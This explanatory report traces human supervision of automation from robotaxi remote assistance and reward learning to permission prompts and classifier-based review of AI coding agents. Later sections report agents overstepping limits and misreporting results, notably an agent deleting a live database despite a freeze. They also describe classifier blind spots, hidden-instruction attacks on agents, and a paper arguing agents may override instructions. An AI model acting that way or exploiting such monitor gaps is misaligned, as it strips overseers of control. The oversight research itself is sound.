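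Even with more autonomous robots, Calvert wants operators to be able to see what the robot is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it. Matt Johnson, a member of Calvert's doctoral committee, had co-written *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, which argued that machines should be good colleagues. Both the funding and the people link a defence programme to this view of supervision, although the robots are still in a laboratory.

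### Six levels for cars

In January 2014 SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, published J3016, a standard that defines six levels of driving automation. SAE International's *Automated Driving* summarises them by who controls the car, who watches the road and who must take over when the automation cannot cope.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
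|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver |
| 2: partial | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3: conditional | System | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4: high | System | System | System, in certain conditions |
| 5: full | System | System | System, wherever a person could drive |

The biggest change comes between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 the driver is on the loop and has to notice trouble without being told. At level 3 the driver can stop watching but must take over promptly when requested, which is close to the situation that worried Bainbridge. At level 4 the car has to handle the situation even if the person ignores the request.

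SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current revision, states that these roles describe a system's design rather than people's actual behaviour. Someone who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. The levels are therefore useful for assigning duties, but they do not show whether the person supervising a car is paying attention.

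In September 2016, the US transport department told manufacturers to classify their vehicles by the definitions in SAE's J3016 standard. The road safety agency had published its own levels in 2013, and Mobility Engineering Tech's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* describes the decision as a break with them.

J3016's documented links are to civilian scales, though it looks as if it might derive from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute published a set of driving levels in 2012, and an early SAE table compared SAE's levels with the German and American ones. SAE's summaries of the standard mention neither the ten-level scale nor ALFUS, the scheme that NIST developed with defence agencies, but this omission proves little by itself because summaries rarely credit predecessors.

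The definitions are better evidence. J3016 has no equivalent of the ten-level scale's step from approval to veto. It mainly covers attention and fallback, which matter more in a car because a driver cannot approve every turn of the wheel. The ten-level scale may still have had some indirect influence through specialists who knew it, but a claim that Navy funding shaped J3016 would need a citation or a committee record.

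By contrast, some robotics researchers acknowledge Sheridan directly. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies of robots that use large language models. It defines its field using Sheridan's division into supervisory control, teleoperation, automated vehicles and social interaction.

SAE also avoided some of the problems that the Defense Science Board had found in military levels. It called its levels "descriptive rather than normative" and said that they implied no order of introduction to the market. The 2021 revision applies a level to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can have several levels. Yet in its 2014 leaflet SAE also advertised a "step-wise progression through the levels", which sounds rather like the ladder that the Board disliked.

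### Taxis that ask for advice

A level 4 taxi has nobody at the wheel, but people can still help it from a distance. Eley, King and colleagues (2024), in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, note that later versions of the standard took account of fleet operations and remote assistance centres. SAE distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, in which a distant person steers or brakes. Remote assistance usually works like this:

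1. The car meets something that its software cannot confidently interpret, such as traffic cones across its lane. It sends a question and camera images to a support centre.
2. A worker answers the question or suggests a route.
3. The car's software weighs the advice against its own sensor data and does the driving. It can reject the suggestion.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's car project, describes its service in these terms. If the car waits for a worker's answer, that worker is in the loop for that manoeuvre. For most of the journey, nobody is watching closely enough to intervene, so the human is out of the loop.

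In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Under the fan-out formula, if each request takes 30 seconds, a car must go at least 42 × 30 seconds, or 21 minutes, between requests. The real interval can probably be shorter, since not all the cars are on the road at once, but the staff also need some spare time for busy periods.

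Cruise, a former rival owned by General Motors, used more people. It said in 2023 that its cars needed remote help 2% to 4% of the time, and that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At 3%, one person could in theory serve 33 cars if no two ever needed help at once, but Cruise left a margin for the times when they did. The *New York Times* reported that the company employed about 1.5 operations staff per car. As with the Predator's crews, the number of machines per operator did not show how many people the service needed.

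Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some still requested confirmation from human assistants. So many requests arrived at once that the answers were delayed, and waiting cars blocked traffic. More assistants would have helped, as would software that requested confirmation only when the answer was likely to change what the car did.

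Remote workers can also give wrong advice. In January 2024 a Waymo car in San Francisco went through a red light after a remote worker gave it an incorrect instruction, even though the car was able to reject such advice. A moped rider fell, apparently while reacting to the car.

Regulators may limit how many cars a company assigns to each remote worker. Chinese transport ministry guidelines from December 2023 require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. An officer supervising three cars has much more time to watch each one than a worker responsible for 43.

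Remote assistance resembles the arrangement that Ferrell and Sheridan proposed in 1967, but its best-documented link is to space research. In 2017 Nissan presented a system for guiding driverless cars around obstacles and said it had developed the system from NASA software for supervising robots. Defence money had helped train some of the engineers who built driverless cars, but that does not make remote assistance a military invention.

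### Remote workers for household robots

Makers of humanoid robots use teleoperation more openly than taxi companies do. When 1X began taking orders for its NEO home robot in October 2025, it offered owners sessions for chores that the robot could not yet do. A 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset would see through the robot's cameras and control its body. Tesla had also used human operators to help its Optimus robots talk to guests and serve drinks at an event in October 2024.

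The operator completes the chore and also produces an example the software can learn from. This can make an unfinished product useful, but it also lets a stranger look around the owner's home. 1X said that owners would have to approve each session and could put areas off limits. The owner therefore authorises a person to operate the machine, whereas usually a person authorises the machine to act.

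The headset and hand controls resemble those of NimbRo Rescue, but both groups had access to consumer gaming equipment, which could explain the similarity without any influence from DARPA.

### Learning from corrections

A robot that copies recorded demonstrations has trouble when its own small mistakes take it somewhere the demonstrator never went. Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1980s while training a neural network to steer a NavLab vehicle. Good drivers rarely drift towards the edge of the road, so their driving provided few examples of how to recover. Pomerleau added artificially shifted camera images to provide more.

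Suppose a program makes one mistake in 10,000 steps in familiar situations, and a run lasts 1,000 steps. It has about a 10% chance of making a mistake during the run. If it recovers at once, it will average 0.1 wrong steps per run. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it will do the wrong thing for the rest of the run, about 500 steps on average, so the average rises to about 50 wrong steps per run. In that case, when the error rate is small, doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the expected number of wrong steps.

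In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell, also at Carnegie Mellon, published a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the program learns to copy the demonstration.
2. The program tries the task and records the situations it gets into, including the bad ones.
3. The expert says what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
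4. The program learns from all the examples collected so far, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

The program now gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. If recovery is possible, the expected number of errors grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run rather than to its square. In a racing game, where a person supplied the correct steering, the program stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In another game the expert was a planning program, so the method does not need a human.

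DAgger can be awkward for human experts because they must say how they would steer without feeling the car respond. Drivers normally use that response to make the next correction, as in the crossover model, so their corrections may be poor when they aren't in control. HG-DAgger, a version published in 2019, let the person take over when the car seemed to be in danger. It used these interventions, which DARPA and the Army had counted as failures, as training data.

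Ross, Gordon and Bagnell acknowledged Office of Naval Research grant N00014-09-1-1052, along with support from Canada's science and engineering research council. The grant's title, "Reasoning in Reduced Information Spaces", does not suggest that the Navy was looking for a new way to supervise machines. The Navy helped pay for the method, but the researchers seem to have chosen the human's role in it themselves.

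### Learning from scores

An expert who corrects a robot has to know the right action. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin published in 2009, the person only has to recognise good or bad behaviour. The trainer watches the program and presses a button to reward or punish it. The program learns to predict those scores and then follows this rule:

a* = argmax H(s, a)

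- s is the current situation.
- a is an action the program could take.
- H(s, a) is the score the program expects the trainer to give that action.
- a* is the action with the highest expected score.

People take a moment to react, so the program spreads each score over the last few actions. It assumes that the trainer has already considered the consequences, so, unlike many learning programs, it does not add up predicted rewards far into the future. This lets it learn quickly, but also means that a trainer with poor foresight will teach it poor behaviour.

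People trained TAMER in three games of Tetris to clear about 65 lines per game. Programs that learned from the game itself eventually did much better but needed far more practice. The scores people gave TAMER were therefore most useful at the start, when it knew very little.

In this period, Stone's laboratory acknowledged support from DARPA, the National Science Foundation, the Federal Highway Administration and General Motors. This list covers the whole laboratory and does not show which sponsor paid for TAMER or why, so it is weaker evidence than a grant for that particular project.

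The Army's interest is easier to document in later work. *UT Leads Defense Research in Robotics*, published by UT Austin, describes a partnership with the Army since 2019 that included APPLE, a method that lets people without expert knowledge improve a robot's navigation by giving feedback. Garrett Warnell of the Army Research Laboratory worked with Stone's students. He and Stone had also helped develop Deep TAMER, a version of TAMER for neural networks published in 2018. Here the Army took up and extended an idea that university researchers had already developed.

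### From robots to language models

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI and DeepMind, asked people to compare two short video clips of a program's behaviour instead of scoring each action. Their system learned a reward, a number for how good each clip was, and used it to predict the person's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

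R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards for the two clips, and e is about 2.72. If clip A has a reward of 2 and clip B a reward of 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. The system adjusts its rewards until the predictions match people's choices as well as possible, then trains the program to earn more reward. With about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, it taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip without anyone having to demonstrate one or write a formula for it.

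In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues cite Knox and Stone and note that TAMER also learned a reward from people, though in simpler settings. This citation links a laboratory with some DARPA funding to one of the main methods for training language models. But Christiano and colleagues say their basic approach follows earlier work by Riad Akrour and colleagues in France, so TAMER was one influence among several. DAgger belongs to a related line of research, and its best-known use with language models is training a small model on a larger model's corrections, with no person involved.

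OpenAI applied the preference method to language models in 2019. For InstructGPT, in 2022, it hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's attempts. One version of InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Testers preferred its answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was not trained this way.

The contractors were teachers, so once the model was in use, no answer waited for their approval.

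## How people supervise general-purpose AI agents, 2023 to 2026

Human approval mattered less while language models only produced text, because a bad answer had no effect until somebody acted on it. From about 2023, developers began to give models tools for running programs, changing files and sending messages. A general-purpose AI agent is a system built on a large language model that uses such tools to carry out open-ended tasks over many steps. An agent can delete a file before anyone notices that it is about to, so developers had to decide which actions should wait for a person's approval.

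Most of the evidence about these decisions comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions on the company's public API.

### The parts of an agent's oversight

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works on a developer's own files and runs commands on the developer's computer. People and software keep it in check in several ways, and rival products have versions of most of them:

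- A permission prompt is a request for approval before a particular action. The agent waits for the answer, so the person is in the loop.
- Rules settle some requests in advance. An allow rule lets a certain kind of command run without a prompt, a deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule always produces a prompt.
- A sandbox is a closed-off area in which the operating system limits the files an agent can change and the websites it can reach.
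- Plan approval comes before the work starts. The agent studies the problem and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit anything until the person accepts the plan.
- Interruption lets a person stop the agent halfway through and redirect it. This puts the person on the loop.
- A classifier is a second AI model that judges an action before it runs, and allows or blocks it.

A sandbox limits what a running command can reach, whereas prompts, rules and classifiers determine whether the command runs at all. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers in Codex, its coding agent. The sandbox determines what Codex can do, with internet access off by default, and a separate policy determines when Codex must ask for approval. A good sandbox also reduces the need to ask. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that letting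 sandboxed commands run without approval cut prompts by 84%.

### One coding task

Suppose a hotel's developer asks Claude Code to find out why some bookings show the wrong date and submit a fix for review. The agent reads the code and proposes a plan that includes correcting old entries in the live database. The developer rejects the plan, tells the agent to leave the live database alone, and accepts a second plan. The developer also chooses "auto mode", in which a classifier replaces most permission prompts. The table shows the rest of the task under the settings Anthropic documents for Claude Code.

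| Action | What decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the booking code | Built-in rule | Runs at once |
| Edit two files in the project | Built-in rule | Runs at once, and the developer can undo it later |
| Run the project's tests | The developer's allow rule | Runs at once |
| Install a package that the project already lists | Classifier | Runs |
| Run a script that would change the live database | Classifier | Does not run, so the agent uses a test copy |
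| Upload the fix to the team's shared code | The developer's ask rule | Waits for the developer |
| Merge the fix into the main version | Classifier | Does not run until a person has approved the fix |

The developer is in the loop for the plan, the upload and the merge. For the rest of the work, the developer is on the loop while watching the screen and out of the loop while at lunch. In Manual mode, Claude Code would also have needed the developer's approval for the edits, the package and the script.

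The classifier treats the instruction about the live database as a reason to block the script, but Claude Code does not store that instruction as a rule. The classifier finds it by rereading the conversation, so the instruction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

Permission given in conversation has to be specific. If the developer writes "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of the code), the classifier still blocks the action until the developer names the branch. The approval normally covers only that one action.

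When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. If the classifier does not reach a verdict, the action does not run. When Claude Code runs unattended in Manual mode, it refuses any action that would need approval. It does not go ahead without an answer, unlike Friday, the office assistant from 2000, which decided for itself when its owner did not reply.

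Some agents delegate work to other agents. In auto mode, the classifier checks the task before a helper agent starts, each action the helper takes, and its report when it finishes.

### How the classifier judges an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage is a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags something, the model processes the same input again and reasons about it before deciding.

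The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because these could sway it toward a bad decision. But without them, if the agent deletes "job 123", the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked that number up or invented it.

The engineers tested an early version on three sets of actions:

| Test | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
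|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowed the action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Allowed the action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage avoided about 810 unnecessary blocks in 10,000 actions, but it also let dangerous actions through more often. The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday use, though it represents only about nine actions.

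In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the shared history. It judged danger better than authority, and judging authority is the main thing a human authoriser contributes. The engineers conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action.

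### What users chose in early 2026

Claude Code still asked for approval by default when Anthropic published its study in February 2026, so users who wanted fewer prompts had to change the settings. The researchers found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, ending when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic concluded that people were moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary, or from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

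The interruption rate is weak evidence that people were watching for danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, and interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have stopped a harmful action, but the study has no separate count of these.

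The longest turns would also be hard to watch. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Bainbridge thought people could keep up effective visual attention for only half an hour.

Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. In its February study, Anthropic called this an important kind of oversight. But according to the company's current documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without asking such questions, so the new default may weaken this safeguard.

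A second part of the study covered 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

Anthropic listed several limits:

- The data covered one company's models over a few months.
- Claude classified the conversations, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them. In checks, it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound.
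- The researchers could not always tell real work from tests, or see checks that customers made later.
- The default settings steered new users towards approval, and experienced users may have interrupted more because their tasks were harder.
- Software is unusually easy to test and review, so people in other fields may supervise agents differently.

The comparison between new and experienced users has another problem. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

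Anthropic advised governments not to require human approval of every action an agent takes, because this would slow people down without necessarily improving safety. The company sells agents and benefits if they run without interruption, so the advice needs better evidence than user habits.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention when they are asked to approve many actions, most of them harmless. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. At ten seconds each, 500 requests would take 83 minutes, and the reviewer would probably stop reading long before the end. The paper therefore treats attention as a limited resource that designers should reserve for the actions that most need it.

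Military laboratories had studied similar lapses in people who monitor machines, but the research on permission prompts has well-documented civilian origins. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) traces concern about inattentive approval to studies of computer security. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people tend to accept a consent request without much thought if it looks like familiar small print. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few people paid attention to permission screens when installing an app.

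Agents make informed consent harder because an approval prompt often shows a command but not its effects. For example, a prompt may ask to run a setup script without showing what the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both).

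*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns developers against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. It recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Careful users could also approve that many, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, but people can also reject a plan because they want a different solution.

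Almost half of command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of these rules let nearly any program run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For many users, then, the realistic alternative to a classifier was almost no review.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on code in a test environment and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, the research company replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these dangerous commands ran. The classifier judged the same commands.

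The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often each caught something that the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either could stop a command, both together would have stopped

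(937 + 6) / 1,053 = 943 / 1,053 = 89.6%

People caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so adding a person to the classifier would have raised the success rate by only 0.6 percentage points. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 13.6% of those commands, or 16. The commands the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people too.

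The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way alongside a classifier. They might pay even less attention because they expected it to catch everything, a form of automation bias, or more attention if it left them only a few prompts to read. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. Fewer prompts would probably help, although even 17% is very low.

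The design has other limits. The testers may have been careless because they had no project of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. A developer at work might recognise the name of a live database that meant nothing to a tester. Each person saw only one planted command, so the test can't show whether people become more careful after a mistake. It also didn't measure how often people or the classifier blocked harmless commands.

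Evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The test is good evidence against relying on routine prompts, but it did not include an expert with time to examine a few important actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August, and later extended it to interactive sessions on all plans.

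### Other developers

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that replaces the user in reviewing Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI reported that sessions in this mode stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions in manual mode. The agent approved around 99% of the actions it reviewed, compared with 97% for Claude Code's users, so a high approval rate alone does not show that a reviewer is inattentive.

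People still decide some questions. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, requests to let Codex operate another application on the user's computer go to the user.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, made its own version the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations. Cursor's classifier can open files before it allows or blocks an action, so it can read a script the agent is trying to run. Anthropic's classifier has access to less information, but is harder for the agent to influence.

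Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare its agent with Codex by using hidden instructions to try to turn each against its users. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. But Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all of the attacks even with permission checks switched off, which left very few for auto mode's classifier to catch. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

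The coding agent Devin also reduces prompts by having users approve a whole plan. GitHub's Copilot lets users approve one action or grant broader permission for the session. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between repeated approval and automated review they could not inspect.

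### Five roles for the user

An agent's settings can become so complicated that it helps to ask what is left for the person to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role of the user:

| Level | User's role | Control the user must have | Example from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: operator | Plans the work and asks for help when needed | Approves or requests each action | Microsoft Copilot |
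| 2: collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3: consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Can give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4: approver | Approves important actions and helps when the agent is stuck | Can set which actions need approval | Devin |
| 5: observer | Reads the activity log | Has an emergency off switch | Voyager |

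The confusingly named OpenAI Operator, a web-browsing agent, belongs at level 2 because its user could take over the browser.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from ability. A very capable agent can be at level 1 if its designers make it consult the user before every action. The researchers suggest measuring autonomy by first testing an agent alone and then adding human help until it succeeds. They also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate.

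Claude Code doesn't fit neatly on the scale. In Manual mode it plans the work itself, as at level 3 or 4, but asks about most actions, as at level 1. In auto mode the user has less to approve than at level 4 but can still redirect the agent, which an observer at level 5 cannot do. Feng and colleagues worried that approvers would lose interest and approve actions without thinking, but did not settle how to prevent this.

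### Which scales cite the Navy's

Feng and colleagues don't cite Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report, although their five roles look like a shorter version of its ten levels. They build on a 2024 proposal by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind for classifying AI by performance and autonomy. Their sources for the definition of autonomy include a 2005 robotics book by George Bekey, who wrote the NASA-funded tutorial on human operators in 1969. That citation is a documented link to older control research, through work funded by NASA rather than the Navy.

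The clearest citation of the Navy's 1978 scale is in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a method for companies to rate the risk of their own agents. The paper traces levels of automation from the 1978 scale through the four-function model of 2000 to SAE's driving levels. It rates an agent's autonomy risk as low if a person must approve every action, medium if a person can intervene, and high if nobody supervises the agent in real time. But it uses Feng's roles for its five autonomy levels and includes the Navy's scale mainly as history.

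Other scales have different sources:

- *OS-MAP* (2025), a test for agents that operate computers, has five levels modelled on SAE's.
- *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) uses levels from 0 to 5 and compares them with ten "Levels of Robot Autonomy" from research on robots.
- Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also adapted SAE's levels in 2025, according to Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*.

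Lassiter and Bent compare the scales of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, Morris and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and the OECD. The OECD's is closest in substance to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale. It separates systems that need approval ("human-in-the-loop") from systems that act unless a person stops them ("human-on-the-loop"). The comparison does not mention Sheridan and Verplank, so on this evidence the similarity could have arisen in many ways.

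### What the Pentagon asks of reviewers

In September 2026 the Pentagon set rules for AI-assisted software development. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) applies to software across the department, but exempts research and prototypes until they enter acquisition or operational use. It encourages AI use and holds developers "fully accountable" for any code they produce with it. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took this to mean that staff could face consequences if something went wrong.

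The department requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to security or safety, such as the software that checks passwords. A new menu colour would probably not need this approval. For other code, the department requires the same or similar review and testing as for code written by hand. This code must be checked for security flaws, subtle bugs and licensing problems, but the instruction does not require a person to do the checking.

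The required approval applies to a finished change, not to each command an agent runs while writing it. In the hotel example, it would come at the merge. The reviewer can look at the whole change without hurrying, unlike someone answering prompts in the middle of other work. On this point the Pentagon is stricter about critical software than about weapons, since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. There is usually time to review a software change, but not a response to an incoming rocket.

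The instruction also requires records of which AI models developers used, and training for appropriate staff on the security flaws that AI tends to introduce. But it sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many changes one person may approve in a day, so a tired reviewer could satisfy the approval requirement without understanding the code. Code.mil, a Pentagon guide to software development, says generative AI moves developers "from creators to reviewers". Bainbridge warned about much the same change in chemical plants.

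In this case the Pentagon appears to have borrowed from civilian software developers. The instruction recommends "commercial best practices" and directs the department to share code internally on the model of open-source projects, in which contributors submit changes for others to review.

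## Which conventions carry over to AI agents and which do not

A Pentagon reviewer deciding whether to approve a finished software change has time that no Patriot crew had. Differences like this determine how much of the older practice makes sense for AI agents. Engineers who designed controls for remote arms, drones and air-defence systems mostly relied on seven conditions: a bounded task, a known set of actions, a trained operator, a chain of command, a machine slow enough to follow, a visible state and a clear boundary of operation. Several of these conditions did not always hold in military use either, sometimes with fatal results.

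### The task and the actions

Brooks's remote arm had to remove a nut. The job ended when the nut came off, which the arm could detect by pulling. A coding agent's task usually has an end too, but its scope is vague. An agent asked to fix the dates in a hotel's booking system might also rewrite the calendar, which its user may not want.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and then analysed 102 discussion threads on Reddit. Developers there complained that agents changed the criteria for success partway through or added work that was not in the plan. In long sessions, an agent could start building on its own earlier assumptions. Before starting, one developer wrote a "change contract" listing the files the agent could edit, the expected behaviour and what the agent must not touch. Mission orders and hardware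 set many of these limits for a military robot, but an agent's user has to write them down and then check the result for unplanned work as well as mistakes.

An AI agent's possible actions are also much harder to list. Brooks's operator had a panel of buttons, and a Patriot crew mainly had to decide whether to fire. Arkin could write prohibitions for the ethical governor because it had only one kind of action to check. An agent that can run programs can also write new ones, and the same command may be harmless in one folder and disastrous in another. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions and failures in advance, because people use agents for their flexibility. Agents also sometimes invent tools that do not exist or misreport what a tool returned.

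A list of banned commands will therefore have gaps, so it is safer to limit the damage any command can do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes how an agent on a coding platform deleted a live database in 2025 despite an explicit freeze on changes. The data could be recovered from a snapshot, and the platform's owner then separated live data from the data that developers work on.

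### The operator and the chain of command

Armed forces choose and train their operators, and can bar them from using a machine until they qualify. The Army trained its 2003 Patriot crews badly, but it was responsible for their training.

By contrast, anyone with a subscription can run a coding agent. Anthropic examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, partly to find out whether people without formal coding experience could direct it through complex work. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but that practice may not teach them to notice its mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that even experts can rely too much on AI when the work is slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced developer uses an unfamiliar programming language. Agent developers therefore need default settings that protect users with no training.

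In a military chain of command, one person often wants a result, another authorises the means and a third operates the controls. An AI agent's user usually fills all three roles. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating these roles, because someone who benefits from the finished work has a reason not to stop it. Ghanem proposes an operator who approves individual actions, a supervisor who sets limits and can halt the system, and an owner who decides what the system is for and answers for the results. A freelance developer, unlike a bank, could not employ a separate person for each role.

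Military subordinates are also supposed to obey lawful orders, but *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* argues that AI agents should sometimes refuse instructions, as a guide dog does when its handler tells it to walk in front of a car. The agent would work out the plan behind an instruction and compare it with standing goals such as keeping the user safe. If the two conflicted, it could suggest another plan, ask a question or override the instruction. The paper cites the Electric Elves, a project DARPA funded.

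Refusal is usually safe in software, since the user can still do the job another way. The paper also describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that breaks through a fence to carry explosives away from a fire. If an agent may break its limits whenever it finds a good enough reason, nobody can rely on those limits. The override rule in Arkin's governor, which made it easier to stop a shot than to permit one, would suit AI agents better.

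### Speed and visibility

The operator of an undersea arm could watch every movement, but an agent's user can't read all the output as it appears. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while an average adult reads about five. The C-RAM gun was also too fast for its operator, but most software work can be delayed, so a user can let the agent finish and inspect the work before it takes effect.

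Developers have adapted supervisory control to coding agents. Park and colleagues started from Sheridan's account, in which the supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. Planning and monitoring carried over with little change. Teaching at the start of a task merged with planning, because a plan in ordinary language already serves as the agent's instructions. Sheridan had counted checking the results as part of monitoring, but the developers treated it as a separate stage. They also had a waiting stage, when they left the agent alone and did something else, in one case watching YouTube.

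In their first 30 Reddit threads, Park and colleagues found 366 passages about reviewing finished work and only 73 about monitoring work in progress. The study directly links Sheridan's work to AI agents. But the researchers showed the 19 developers Sheridan's stages before asking them to draw their own, which may have made his framework seem to fit better than it does.

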